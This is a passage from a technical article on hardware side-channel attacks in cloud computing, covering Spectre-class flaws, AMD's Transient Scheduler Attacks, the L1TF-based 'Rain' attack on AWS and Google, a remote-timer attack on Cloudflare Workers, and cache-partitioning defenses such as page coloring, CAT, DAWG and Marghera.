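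Code can behave differently when the processor speculatively starts executing in the middle of it. Instructions on Intel and AMD processors vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor begins. A harmless-looking constant in the attacker's program can become part of a gadget, a sequence of instructions that leaks memory. The processor may also start just after a safety check and skip it.

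VUSec built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel, which compiles small filter programs on behalf of ordinary users. One read memory on modern Intel processors at eight bytes per second, despite all the enabled defenses. At that speed, copying 16 gigabytes would take about 63 years, so the attacker has to know where to look. The researchers used the kernel's list of running programs to find the one they wanted, then searched its memory for the hash of the administrator's password.

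The evidence for the other targets is weaker. In Firefox, the researchers estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second but did not build a complete attack. Oracle's GraalVM runtime restricts untrusted programs by adjusting every address before they use it. A stale prediction could send the processor past that adjustment, but in the experiments the runtime's own activity erased the predictions before an attack could use them. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists three makers of affected designs, but the published speed applies only to Intel. The Linux attacks ran on the kernel they targeted, so in a cloud they mainly concern tenants whose containers share a kernel, not those in separate virtual machines.

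### AMD's corrected position, November 2026

Transient Scheduler Attacks exploit a shortcut in AMD's first-level data cache. To avoid checking every slot in a cache set, the processor predicts the right one from a microtag, a short hash of the address. *SKYFALL*, which describes a related attack, explains that different addresses can have the same microtag. A load can therefore appear to find its data in a slot that holds something else.

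AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes false completions, in which a load appears to finish but supplies a wrong value. That value may belong to another program or virtual machine. The processor may start the instructions that depend on the load, using the wrong value, before it detects the error. It then repeats the load and those instructions with the right value.

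The usual cache readout doesn't work here because loads and stores that receive the wrong value don't change the cache. But the value can affect how long other instructions take. For example, if an instruction took longer for large numbers than for small ones, its timing would reveal something about the value it received.

AMD described two versions of TSA. TSA-L1 exposes data in the first-level cache and could leak it from the hypervisor to a virtual machine or from one virtual machine to another. TSA-SQ exposes data from the store queue, which holds writes in progress. AMD considered TSA-SQ a risk mainly between the kernel and ordinary programs, because the queue is small and other writes would probably overwrite a neighbor's data before an attacker could read it. For either version, the attacker must run code on the machine and will usually need to trigger the victim's activity many times.

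In July 2025, AMD wrongly said that only one processor family was vulnerable. Xen's security advisory *x86* (2025) identified that family's designs as Zen 3 and Zen 4. Sixteen months later, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported that AMD now says its newer Zen 5 processors are "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors." Zen 5 also has a third flaw, which the Xen project calls TSA-Fill and which may expose data in the first-level cache. Google had already applied defenses between virtual machines when it announced the problem, but customers still had to update their operating systems to protect programs within the same machine. Neither company reported any attacks.

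Anyone who relied on AMD's 2025 list had no reason to apply the defense on Zen 5. A processor may be missing from such a list only because nobody has yet found the right conditions for an attack.

Earlier work had tied microtags to the virtual addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL* found that AMD processors also compute them from physical addresses and from addresses internal to the processor, which can expose data that no program's virtual addresses reach. The attacker needs privileged software on the host, so an ordinary tenant could not carry out this attack on a neighbor. It threatens confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep it secret even from the cloud provider. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the attacker as a rogue cloud host.

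## How cloud providers responded to Spectre and Meltdown

The large cloud providers learned of Spectre and Meltdown months before the public did. They prepared their defenses under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until companies have had time to fix it. Project Zero, a Google security team that discovered the attacks, normally allows 90 days for a fix, but it made an exception because the flaws affected so many machines and were so hard to fix.

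### January 2018

Google began installing defenses against Spectre variant 1 and Meltdown in September 2017, and by December it had protected all its cloud services against variant 2 as well, Google vice president Treynor Sloss wrote in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance* (2018). Google moved running virtual machines to other hosts during the updates, so customers didn't have to restart anything. Treynor Sloss reported that no customer contacted support about the updates.

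Microsoft had updated most of Azure by the time the news broke on January 3, 2018, but some customers' virtual machines still needed a restart. Microsoft's *Securing Azure customers from CPU vulnerability* (2018) announced that customers could no longer choose when to restart and that automatic restarts would begin that afternoon. According to AWSInsider (2018), AWS said that only a very small percentage of its EC2 virtual machines remained unprotected and that it would protect them within hours.

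Cloud providers could patch their own hypervisors but not the operating systems that customers ran inside virtual machines. AWS's *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018) stated that no virtual machine could read the memory of another or of the hypervisor. It still urged customers to update their operating systems, because one program could attack another, or the kernel, within the same virtual machine. Those updates were not enough on older paravirtualized machines, so AWS advised customers who ran untrusted code on them to switch to a newer type. Customers of Lambda, its serverless product, did not need to act because AWS managed the operating system for them.

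### What the fixes changed

Kernel page-table isolation, the fix for Meltdown, gives each program two sets of page tables, which translate its addresses. While the program runs, the processor uses a set that leaves out almost all of the kernel, so a Meltdown attack finds no translation for the forbidden address and cannot read it. When the program makes a system call, which asks the kernel to do something such as read a file, the processor switches to the full set and switches back afterwards.

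The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. If the two switches add 0.2 microseconds to each call, a program that makes 10,000 calls a second loses 0.2% of its time, and one that makes 500,000 loses 10%. Google's *More details about mitigations for the CPU Speculative Execution issue* (2018) reported a negligible effect on most of the company's workloads and warned that small test programs could exaggerate it.

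Spectre variant 2 was harder to fix. Treynor Sloss writes that for several months Google expected to have to turn off the processor features that the attack exploited. In tests, this slowed many applications considerably and made their speed depend on what else was running on the same core. Then Paul Turner, a Google engineer, invented the retpoline, which replaces indirect branches with a code sequence that an attacker can't misdirect.

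A retpoline takes advantage of the way processors handle function calls. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the address to come back to in memory, and also in a small internal record that it uses for predictions. A retpoline works as follows:

1. The program makes a call, so that both copies of the return address point to a harmless loop.
2. It overwrites the copy in memory with the destination it really wants.
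3. It executes a return. The processor predicts from its internal record and goes around the loop until the real destination arrives from memory, then jumps there.

A program that uses retpolines instead of indirect branches isn't affected by an attacker who has trained the processor to mispredict those branches. However, the processor never predicts the destination correctly, so it always has to wait. Treynor Sloss reported "almost no performance loss" when Google combined retpolines with other optimizations.

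Processor makers also released updates to microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor, that let operating systems restrict branch prediction. AWS installed Intel's update, then turned off parts of it after a small number of virtual machines and applications crashed. AWS said its other defenses still covered every known attack.

Spectre variant 1 has no general fix, so programmers have to find and change each vulnerable bounds check. A common repair uses arithmetic to force an out-of-range index to zero. If a caller asks for item 4,000 of a 16-item list, the processor may still predict that the check will succeed, but it then reads item 0 instead of a secret.

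AWS said it had seen no meaningful slowdown for the overwhelming majority of workloads. But Microsoft said the fixes significantly slowed servers and some personal computers, as Data Center Knowledge reported. Google and AWS published no measurements with their assurances, so customers had to run their own tests.

### Defenses against L1 Terminal Fault

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which became public in August 2018, lets a virtual machine read anything in its core's first-level data cache, including data that belongs to others. Newer Intel processors fix the flaw in hardware. On older ones, the only complete fix is to stop using the hardware's second stage of address translation, which slows virtual machines so much that providers instead left the cache readable and tried to keep sensitive data out of it.

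The first measure is to flush (empty) the cache before the hypervisor hands a core back to a virtual machine. To reduce overhead, Linux by default skips the flush if the hypervisor has run only code that developers had checked for this purpose.

Flushing doesn't help if another tenant is using the core's second hardware thread at the same moment. A provider can turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), but this considerably reduces the work a server can do. Core scheduling reduces capacity less. It allows two virtual machines to share a core only if they are in the same trust group, so in a public cloud both threads normally run one tenant's work.

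An attacker can still run on one thread while the hypervisor runs on the other. Strict core scheduling prevents this by pausing the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs, which again slows the system a lot. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit the short time the hypervisor runs. The table is based on a comparison by Hertogh and colleagues.

| Defenses on an affected processor | Can the attacker read data a neighbor loaded? | Can the attacker read data the hypervisor loaded? |
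|---|---|---|
| No flushing | Yes | Yes |
| Flushing, with different tenants on one core | Yes | Yes |
| Flushing and core scheduling | No | Yes |
| Flushing every time, with strict core scheduling or SMT off | No | No |

Most of the hypervisor's own data is of little interest to an attacker. But a Linux hypervisor normally maps all of the host's physical memory in its page tables, including every tenant's. If an attacker can make the hypervisor load another tenant's memory, an attack that leaks data the hypervisor has loaded can leak that tenant's secrets.

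A provider can prevent this by leaving tenants' memory out of the hypervisor's page tables. The hypervisor then has no address for another tenant's secret and can't load it into the cache, even speculatively. AWS built this into its Nitro hypervisor.

Google engineers developed a related design called address space isolation. In the slides *Address Space Isolation (ASI)*, Weisse, Shahid and colleagues described existing defenses as either slow or incomplete. In their design, the hypervisor normally runs with a restricted set of page tables that omits sensitive data. It switches to the full set when it needs that data, and it has to take slow precautions such as flushing only when it switches. The design could also help against flaws in other parts of a core. Chartre and Wilk, in *Address Space Isolation*, point out that microarchitectural data sampling had revealed more hardware that two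 threads share besides the first-level cache.

On August 16, 2018, AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) announced that the company had updated all EC2 hosts. Google also installed defenses that year. For seven years, nobody publicly demonstrated a realistic attack on either cloud.

### Rain: two harmless flaws combined

In August 2025, Hertogh and colleagues published an attack that combined L1TF with half of a Spectre gadget. A half gadget reads a secret past a bounds check, which brings the secret into the first-level cache, where L1TF can read it. The half gadget doesn't then use the secret to choose a cache line, the step that would reveal its value in a full Spectre attack, so developers considered such code harmless and it remained common.

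The attacker rents a virtual machine with two virtual processors. One calls a routine hypervisor service whose code contains a half gadget, which makes the hypervisor speculatively load memory the attacker has chosen. The other uses L1TF to read that memory from the cache before the hypervisor finishes. Both virtual processors have to run on the same core, and core scheduling, which providers had adopted to keep different customers from sharing a core, automatically put them there.

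The attack read about one byte per second. At that speed, copying the roughly 800 gigabytes of memory in one of Google's hosts would take 25,000 years, so the researchers had to know where to look. They followed the hypervisor's records from their virtual machine to the list of programs on the host, and from there to the victim's virtual machine. There they found the private key that Nginx, a common web server, used for its TLS connections.

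On Google's hosts, about half the bytes read at this speed were wrong because of an additional defense that Google has not made public. A single error could send the search to the wrong place, so the researchers checked every few steps that they had reached the kind of record they expected, and went back if they hadn't. They could also check whether they had read the key's two primes correctly, because a number with a misread digit is almost never prime.

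On mostly idle hosts, 25 of 28 runs recovered the complete key, in 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time went into finding the half gadget's starting point in memory, which took from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took less than half an hour. Noise from other tenants did little to protect the victim. When other virtual machines kept the caches, disks and network busy, all ten runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

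The researchers used ordinary customer accounts and had no inside information. They rented whole hosts to avoid putting other customers' data at risk, so the times don't include getting onto a victim's host. Both providers confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software. Neither provider's monitoring detected the attack during several months of experiments, although Google had been watching for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

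### Why AWS lost less than Google

AWS and Google had both chosen cache flushing and ordinary core scheduling, and the same half gadget worked on both. The attack was more accurate on AWS, where it read about 95% of bytes correctly, but there it revealed only the hypervisor's own data, including the presence of other virtual machines on the host. It couldn't read those machines' memory because AWS had removed that memory from the page tables that the half gadget relied on, whereas Google's hypervisor could still reach all of its virtual machines' memory.

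Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro were not at risk. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, their report to the two companies. They reported that they had eventually read the hypervisor's records about another virtual machine. AWS had removed these records from one part of the page tables but not from another. AWS has not published exactly what it removes, and the researchers didn't check whether tenants' data remained in places such as input and output buffers. The hypervisor's own data can also help an attacker exploit an ordinary software bug, for example by revealing where things are in memory.

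After the researchers reported the attack in May 2025, both companies fixed the half gadget. Google also deployed address space isolation on its affected processors and paid the researchers $151,515. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*, the payment was the first award at the highest level of Google's cloud bounty program.

Hertogh and colleagues could not find out how many hosts had been vulnerable. They estimated from published specifications that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors, and 4 of Google's 20, might run on affected hardware. They did not attack Azure, so their results don't show how well Microsoft's defenses would have held up.

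### Patching gadgets or removing secrets

A half gadget is a bounds check followed by a read, one of the most common patterns in programming, and no existing tool finds every exploitable case. Google had already set out in 2020 to repair, one at a time, all the half gadgets it could find in KVM, the part of Linux that its own and AWS's hypervisors are based on. Hertogh and colleagues found another within a few hours of reading the code.

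Suppose a hypervisor contains 200 exploitable half gadgets and a review has a 99% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and an attacker needs only one that the review missed. New code also keeps adding more half gadgets.

If the hypervisor can't reach tenants' memory, an undiscovered gadget can't load it either. The provider must instead decide which data are sensitive and find every place where the hypervisor keeps them. If it misses some, only those data are exposed, whereas an overlooked gadget in Google's hypervisor exposed the memory of every tenant on the host. Patching is still worthwhile, because fixing a single gadget adds almost no overhead and blocks a known attack immediately.

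### Cloudflare Workers: many tenants in one process

Cloudflare chose weaker isolation in return for speed in Workers, its service for running customers' programs in data centers near their users. Schwarzl and Pedersen explain in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of tenants can share a single operating-system process. Each tenant has its own isolate, a separate area of memory managed by V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome. V8 checks that a program uses only its own memory. Isolates start quickly, and the server can switch between tenants with little overhead.

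But all these tenants share one set of page tables, so an attacker who gets the processor to speculatively skip V8's checks can read another tenant's memory. Kernel page-table isolation and the hypervisor defenses don't help, because the attack stays within one process. Chrome's developers had the same problem and moved different websites into separate processes. Cloudflare kept the shared process and tried to make attacks impractical.

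Cloudflare's first defense was to prevent programs on its Workers platform from timing their own computation. A Worker's clock stands still while the program computes and moves forward only when the program sends or receives data. Cloudflare also disallowed multiple threads and shared memory, so an attacker can't build a substitute clock by racing two threads.

In 2021, Schwarzl and others demonstrated an attack that got the time from another server instead. To make the difference between a fast and a slow memory access large enough to measure, they repeated the speculative read 250,000 times for a single bit. The attack leaked 120 bits an hour, so leaking a 256-bit key would have taken just over two hours. They tested the remote clock only on a local network and assumed that the attacker already shared a process with the victim.

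Cloudflare responded with Dynamic Process Isolation, which looks for programs that behave like Spectre attacks and moves them into separate processes. It counts events such as wrong branch predictions, divides the count by a measure of how often the processor looked up instruction addresses, and treats programs with unusually high ratios as suspicious. Cloudflare assumed that an attack would be too slow to leak anything useful within 30 seconds. At 120 bits an hour, an attacker would get one bit in that time.

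### A faster attack in 2026

*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on the production service that leaked up to 12 bits a second. Leaking a 256-bit key at that rate would take about 21 seconds. Schwarzl and Pedersen, who both work at Cloudflare, did the research in 2024 and early 2025 with colleagues from the University of Edinburgh.

An attacker's program could easily share a process with the victim's program. When the attacker's program requested the victim's web address, Cloudflare usually started the victim's program in the same process.

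Most of the extra speed came from a better way to amplify the signal. The first-level cache chooses which line to evict by a simple rule based on which lines the program has used recently. The researchers used a pattern of reads that keeps finding its data in the cache if the secret bit has one value and keeps missing if it has the other. One bit therefore changes the speed of thousands of reads, which can add up to a difference of about 400 microseconds before other activity on the processor disturbs the cache. The researchers repeated the procedure 25 times within each measurement to make the difference larger.

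If readings from a remote clock have a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds, an attacker would need about 135 million measurements of each case to detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds with 95% accuracy, according to the formula for network timing. In 253 sessions on Cloudflare's servers, the median difference after amplification was 1.17 milliseconds, which by the same formula would take a single measurement to detect. The researchers used 5 to 40 in practice.

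Schwarzl and colleagues tested several clocks, including one on a server about 1,200 kilometers away, and could distinguish the amplified signals with all of them. They conclude that Cloudflare can't keep programs from using such clocks as long as it lets them connect to outside servers.

The rate of 12 bits a second is a best case. The researchers ran these experiments at night, when the processor was only 10% to 25% busy, with both programs and the clock on one machine they had chosen. The attack was slower and failed more often under heavier load. The 99.16% accuracy, which would leave about two wrong bits in a 256-bit key, comes from a test in which a debugging tool supplied the address to read. In the complete attack, the researchers stole a login token from a second program of their own and reported similar speed and accuracy.

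### Why the detection failed

Dynamic Process Isolation was running during the attack but failed for two reasons. First, it moved a suspicious program only after the program had finished, and the researchers used a feature meant for long-lived applications, such as chats, to keep theirs running for between five and more than 20 hours. Second, the constant messages to the remote clock made the processor run a lot of ordinary networking code. This lowered the ratio that the detector measured, so the attack looked like a program that used the network heavily.

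The two published accounts give the same facts but different assessments. On Cloudflare's blog, Schwarzl and Pedersen call the problem a limitation in the implementation. In the research paper, they and the Edinburgh researchers conclude that both weaknesses are fundamental to this kind of detection. The delay seems fixable, since Cloudflare can check programs while they run and has changed the system to do so. The ratio is harder to fix because attackers control what else their program does, so they can try to make any statistical measure look normal.

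Cloudflare fixed the vulnerability before publishing the attack and found no signs that anyone had exploited it. Since September 2025, it has used memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels each page of memory with one of a few keys and blocks access by any thread that doesn't hold the right one. About 12 keys are available for tenants. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, about 92% of attempts to read a given victim's memory would be blocked because the attacker had a different key. But in a process with 12,000 tenants, about 1,000 would still share the attacker's key.

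To close this gap, Cloudflare combined the keys with the V8 sandbox, which replaces many full memory addresses with shorter ones that can reach only a limited region. Cloudflare assigns the keys in rotation so that no two regions within 32 gigabytes of each other share a key. An attacker who reads past the end of their own region reaches memory with a different key. The sandbox stopped the researchers' method in a local test, but some V8 objects still contain full addresses, and other Spectre gadgets may work.

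A more thorough approach is to keep secrets out of the shared process. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss a proposal called LeakLess, which stores passwords and access tokens in a separate process or on another machine and inserts them into outgoing requests only when needed. A Spectre attack inside the shared process would then be unable to steal them. However, developers would have to mark every secret by hand, and a program that uses a secret directly would still have to bring it into the shared process.

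## Partitioning caches and cores between tenants

Prime+Probe works because one tenant's data can push another's out of a shared cache. Most defenses against Spectre and Meltdown don't prevent this, because they protect the state inside a core or limit what the hypervisor can read. To stop Prime+Probe, a provider can reserve part of the cache for each tenant.

A cache is like a grid whose rows are called sets and whose columns are called ways. A provider can give tenants different sets, which takes only software, or different ways, which needs support from the processor.

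### Page coloring

The hypervisor chooses which physical pages a tenant gets, and part of a page's physical address determines which cache sets the page can use. The hypervisor can therefore divide the cache sets between tenants, a technique called page coloring.

Tofigh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction*, describe how Intel's Skylake server processors use bits 6 to 16 of the physical address to select the cache set. Bits 0 to 11 give the position within a standard four-kilobyte page. The other five set bits, 12 to 16, are the same for the whole page and determine its color, so there are 2⁵ = 32 colors.

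For physical address 1,000,010, which belongs in set 1,289, the calculation is:

- page number = 1,000,010 / 4,096 = 244, remainder 586
- color = 244 mod 32 = 20
- line within the page = 586 / 64 = 9, remainder 10
- set = 20 × 64 + 9 = 1,289

A page has 64 lines, so every page of color 20 uses sets 1,280 to 1,343. If the hypervisor gives one tenant only colors 0 to 15 and another only colors 16 to 31, the first tenant uses sets 0 to 1,023 and the second uses sets 1,024 to 2,047, so neither can evict the other's lines. This holds however the unpublished hash assigns lines to cache slices, because the two tenants never use the same set number in any slice.

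Tenants can't reliably do this themselves, because a virtual machine has access only to its own page numbering. On one Google virtual machine, Tofigh and colleagues found that pages with the same color in the machine's numbering at first also shared a color in the cache. After 12 hours of repeated heavy work, only 43% of them still did, because the hypervisor had moved pages around.

Page coloring ties a tenant's share of the cache to its share of memory. *DAWG* (Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tenant who gets an eighth of the cache must also get an eighth of the machine's memory, and that changing the share means copying data to other pages. Coloring this cache also rules out large pages. The offset within a two-megabyte page uses address bits 0 to 20, which include all five color bits, so every large page spans all 32 colors. Virtual machines depend on large pages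 for speed, because the processor keeps recent address translations in a small buffer, and an entry for a large page covers 512 times as much memory as an entry for a standard one.

The Xen hypervisor can color pages on ARM processors, but Xen Project's *Cache Coloring* presents this as a way to give real-time programs predictable response times.

*StealthMem* (Kim, Peinado and Mainar-Ruiz, 2012) gave each core a few pages whose lines always stayed in the cache, rather than coloring all of memory. Each virtual machine could put its most sensitive data in these pages, and accessing them displaced nothing an attacker could observe. StealthMem also monitored other pages of the same colors to protect the reserved lines without leaving those pages unused. It slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 5.9%. Three ciphers that used the protected pages ran 2% to 5% slower, and adapting them took 3 to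 149 lines of code.

### Cache Allocation Technology and CATalyst

In 2014 Intel added Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) to its server processors. The hypervisor assigns each core to a class and gives each class a set of ways in the last-level cache. When a core loads a new line into that cache, it can evict only lines in its own class's ways. CAT works with large pages and doesn't tie cache space to memory.

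Intel built CAT for performance. A program that reads through a large amount of data once can fill the last-level cache with lines it will never use again. CAT can confine that program to a few ways so that more important programs keep their data in the cache.

*CATalyst* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2016) explains why giving each tenant its own class doesn't work as a security measure. Processors at the time had only four classes, while a cloud might run up to 16 small virtual machines per core, by the paper's estimate. Later processors have more classes, but a provider still can't divide a cache with 11 ways among more than 11 tenants.

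Fixed shares also waste capacity. Suppose a provider divides a 20-megabyte cache evenly among ten tenants. Each gets two megabytes, and a tenant who needs six will keep fetching data from main memory even if the other nine are idle. The provider could adjust the shares to demand, but then tenants could learn about their neighbors' activity from the size of their own share.

CATalyst therefore uses CAT to create just two partitions. On the researchers' eight-core test machine, all tenants shared 18 of the 20 ways. The other two ways held two megabytes, or 512 pages, which the hypervisor pinned in the cache when the machine started:

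1. It put a core into a special class that could load data only into the two reserved ways.
2. It flushed a page from the cache and read it again, which loaded the page into those ways.
3. It returned the core to an ordinary class.

Ordinary classes can't load anything into the reserved ways, so nothing a tenant reads can evict the pinned pages. Each virtual machine can request a few of these pages, and its programs copy sensitive code or data there. Prime+Probe then detects no change, because every access to these pages hits the last-level cache and displaces nothing. Flush+Reload fails too, because the hypervisor never gives the same pinned page to two virtual machines. Even with 16 virtual machines per core, each could have four pages, and the four main AES tables fit in one.

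Liu and colleagues tested CATalyst on an old version of GnuPG that used square-and-multiply. Without protection, a scan of the cache showed the squaring code's clear timing pattern in one cache set. When GnuPG ran the squaring and multiplying code from a pinned page, the pattern disappeared. Losing two cache ways slowed other programs by an average of 0.7% on one benchmark suite and 0.5% on another.

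CATalyst's overhead is low partly because it protects little. Programmers must identify the sensitive code and data in advance, and everything else stays in the shared cache ways. On a server with several processors, the provider must also keep each virtual machine on the processor whose cache holds its protected pages.

### DAWG: separating hits and replacement state

CAT limits which cache ways a core can load new lines into, but the core can still read lines already cached in any of them. Flush+Reload would therefore work across CAT partitions if clouds still let virtual machines share pages.

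Kiriansky and colleagues describe another leak that needs no shared memory. It comes from the replacement state, the bits a cache uses to decide which line to evict next. In one common scheme, a set with four slots is split into two pairs. One bit records which pair to evict from, and each pair has a bit that records which of its two slots to evict from. Every access sets the bits to point away from the slot it accessed.

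Suppose an attacker has slots 1, 2 and 3, and the victim has slot 4. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker reads their lines in slot 3 and then slot 1. The cache will now evict from the pair that contains slots 3 and 4.
2. If the victim reads its line in slot 4, the cache will evict from slots 1 and 2 instead.
3. The attacker loads a new line. If the victim did nothing, this line replaces the one in slot 3, the only slot in that pair that the attacker may use. If the victim read its line, the new line replaces the one in slot 2.
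4. The attacker times reads of their old lines to find out which one is missing.

The victim never evicts any of the attacker's data, but the attacker still learns whether the victim used the set.

DAWG (Dynamically Allocated Way Guard) is a hardware design that closes both leaks. Each tenant has its own ways and its own replacement bits, and can find only lines in its own ways. If two tenants read the same page, the cache keeps a separate copy for each. Kiriansky and colleagues describe the performance overhead as reasonable. The design needs changes to the processor and the operating system. MIT News reported in 2018 that the researchers hoped companies such as Intel would adopt it. Seven years later, Tofigh and colleagues still gave CAT as their example of hardware that divides caches in the cloud.

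Even DAWG doesn't stop every cache leak. Suppose one request makes the victim load a cache line that depends on a secret, and the victim answers a later request faster if that request needs the same line. An attacker who sends both requests can learn about the secret from the response time, although the line never leaves the victim's partition. Kiriansky and colleagues discuss a hypothetical attack of this kind.

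### Randomized caches

Another approach is to let tenants share the whole cache but hide which addresses compete for the same slots. Without that information, an attacker can't build the eviction set that Prime+Probe needs.

CEASER (2018) encrypts each line's address and uses the result to choose the line's cache set. Addresses at regular intervals no longer share a set, so the attacker has to find competing addresses by trial and error. CEASER also changes the encryption key regularly and gradually moves lines to their new sets, so that an eviction set should become useless before the attacker finishes building it. The design slowed programs by about 1%.

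CEASER's security depended on how long the attacker's search took. The methods known at the time removed candidate addresses one by one, so doubling the number of candidates quadrupled the work. Within a year, researchers had shown that attackers could discard whole groups of candidates at once, so doubling the number only doubled the work. To stay secure, CEASER would have had to change keys much more often, which slows the cache down.

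ScatterCache (2019) calculates a different position for a line in each way of the cache. In a cache with eight ways, a line has eight possible slots in different rows, and almost no other line has the same eight.

But an attacker doesn't need a complete match. Suppose one of the attacker's lines shares a single possible slot with the victim's line. There is a 1/8 chance that the victim's line is in that slot and a 1/8 chance that the attacker's line goes there, so the attacker evicts the victim's line with probability 1/64. With 150 such lines, the probability rises to

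1 − (63/64)^150 ≈ 0.91.

In 2021, Purnal and colleagues described an efficient way to find these lines. The attacker fills much of the cache, drops lines that evict one another until all the rest stay cached, and then lets the victim run. If one of the remaining lines disappears, it probably shares a slot with a line that the victim used.

MIRAGE (2021) breaks the connection between a new line's address and the line it evicts. The cache's index has spare entries, so a new line almost always finds a free one. The cache then evicts a line chosen at random from the whole cache. The designers calculated that two lines would compete for a place in the same set less than once in 10,000 years. MIRAGE slowed programs by 2% and needed 17% to 20% more storage.

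Random eviction does not hide how much of the cache a victim uses. A victim that loads a megabyte of new data evicts more of the attacker's lines than one that loads a kilobyte, and the attacker can count how many were evicted. A fixed partition prevents this. Tofigh and colleagues think public clouds are unlikely to use randomized caches soon, because these designs require fundamental changes to the hardware.

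### Resources that a divided cache leaves shared

Partitioning a cache stops leaks through the part the provider has divided, but other shared resources can still leak. *Whispers in the Hyper-space* describes fast covert channels in the cloud that used the memory bus, which StealthMem left shared. USENIX's *A Chance of Clouds*, the program of a 2012 conference session, lists both.

Kiriansky and colleagues likewise exclude several resources from DAWG's protection, including the on-chip network, memory bandwidth and translation buffers. Researchers have used some of these resources to steal keys. In 2018 Gras and colleagues monitored the translation buffer from the second hardware thread of the victim's core and recovered a 256-bit signing key after observing a single signature, with a 98% success rate. Dividing the caches would not have stopped them. *Lord of the Ring(s)* extracted key bits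 from vulnerable RSA and EdDSA code using traffic on the ring that connects cores to cache slices.

Dividing the last-level cache may not stop even an attack that resembles Prime+Probe. The 2024 attack on Google Cloud Run, for example, targeted the snoop filter, the processor's directory of cached lines. Assigning each tenant separate cache ways doesn't by itself divide this directory. Page coloring would divide both the cache and the directory on that processor, because they use the same set numbers.

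Some of these channels reveal more useful information than others. Memory bus traffic can show that a neighbor is busy, but not which cache line it used. That is enough to detect co-residency, but it usually reveals much less about a key than a cache set does. A tenant who needs protection from all of these channels still needs a separate defense for each, unless they rent a dedicated host.

### What clouds separate

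Cloud providers mainly separate tenants by core. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amazon and Azure size virtual machines in whole cores and run them on different physical cores. Amazon's cheaper class of virtual machines is an exception, because its tenants can take turns on a core. Where virtual machines can move between cores, providers rely on core scheduling to keep tenants apart.

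While a tenant has a core to itself, no neighbor can watch its small caches or translation buffers, so the attack by Gras and colleagues doesn't work. But the hypervisor still runs on that core, and data can remain there when another tenant takes over. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues argue in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) that processors' isolation features typically don't cover such leaks, so software makers have to add patches as new attacks appear. In their own tests, they discovered the Transient Scheduler Attacks on AMD processors.

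Tenants with separate cores often still share the last-level cache. Tofigh and colleagues used Prime+Probe for 24 hours on one virtual machine each from AWS, Google and Azure to measure how quickly their program lost cache lines. On AWS and Google, it consistently lost lines faster than on an idle laboratory machine. On Azure, it lost few lines until a brief spike near the end. The neighbors on that Azure host may have been idle, so the result doesn't show that Azure divides the cache.

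Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* describes how Azure's hypervisor uses core scheduling, clears state inside the core and limits its own access to memory while serving a tenant. Microsoft also hardens its cryptographic libraries so they don't leak secrets through side channels. The description doesn't mention dividing the last-level cache in production. If Azure doesn't divide it, the hardened libraries are the main protection against attacks through that cache, and customers who write their own code for handling secrets have to harden that code themselves.

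### Microsoft's design for dividing a whole processor

Volos, Fournet and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs*, tried to separate every shared resource they could identify on one processor. Their system, Marghera, relies on an "isolation contract" that describes, for a given processor model, how to divide the hardware threads and memory so that tenants don't leak information to each other through shared hardware.

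The researchers wrote such a contract for AMD's EPYC 7543P, which has 32 cores on eight chiplets, small pieces of silicon that each have their own last-level cache. A tenant who rents a whole chiplet already has that cache to itself, so Marghera leaves it undivided. Tenants on different chiplets still share main memory banks and the directories that track cached lines, so Marghera divides these by coloring memory pages.

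A coloring scheme for one resource can leave another shared. Hofmann, Fournet and colleagues, in *Gaussian Elimination of Side-channels*, write that earlier schemes covered only individual components and so provided only partial solutions. Suppose four address bits, a, b, c and d, select the places that a page can use:

- directory set: a XOR b, and c
- memory bank: a XOR b XOR c, and d

If the hypervisor gives one tenant the pages with c = 0 and another the pages with c = 1, the tenants use different directory sets but can still share every memory bank. If it divides the pages by a XOR b XOR c, the tenants share neither directory sets nor banks, and no memory goes unused. Hofmann and colleagues developed algorithms that find coloring schemes to isolate all the shared components of a real processor at once. To apply them, the researchers first had to determine experimentally which address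 bits select each directory set and memory bank.

Microsoft measured less than 2% overhead when each tenant had a chiplet and a nearby memory channel. The overhead was up to 4% when tenants had separate chiplets and the hypervisor colored memory in two-megabyte pages. Coloring works with pages this large because address bits above the 21-bit page offset also help select the shared resources.

Separating tenants by chiplet limits this processor to eight tenants, each with at least four cores. If smaller tenants shared a chiplet, the hypervisor would also have to divide that chiplet's last-level cache between them.

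The published research prototype of Marghera eliminated all the side channels the researchers had identified on this processor, but they may have missed others. Microsoft calls the reverse engineering incomplete and says it doesn't scale to the many processor models in a cloud. The company is working with processor makers so that future processors expose to the hypervisor which resources their cores share and how to divide them.

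## Constant-time code in cryptography

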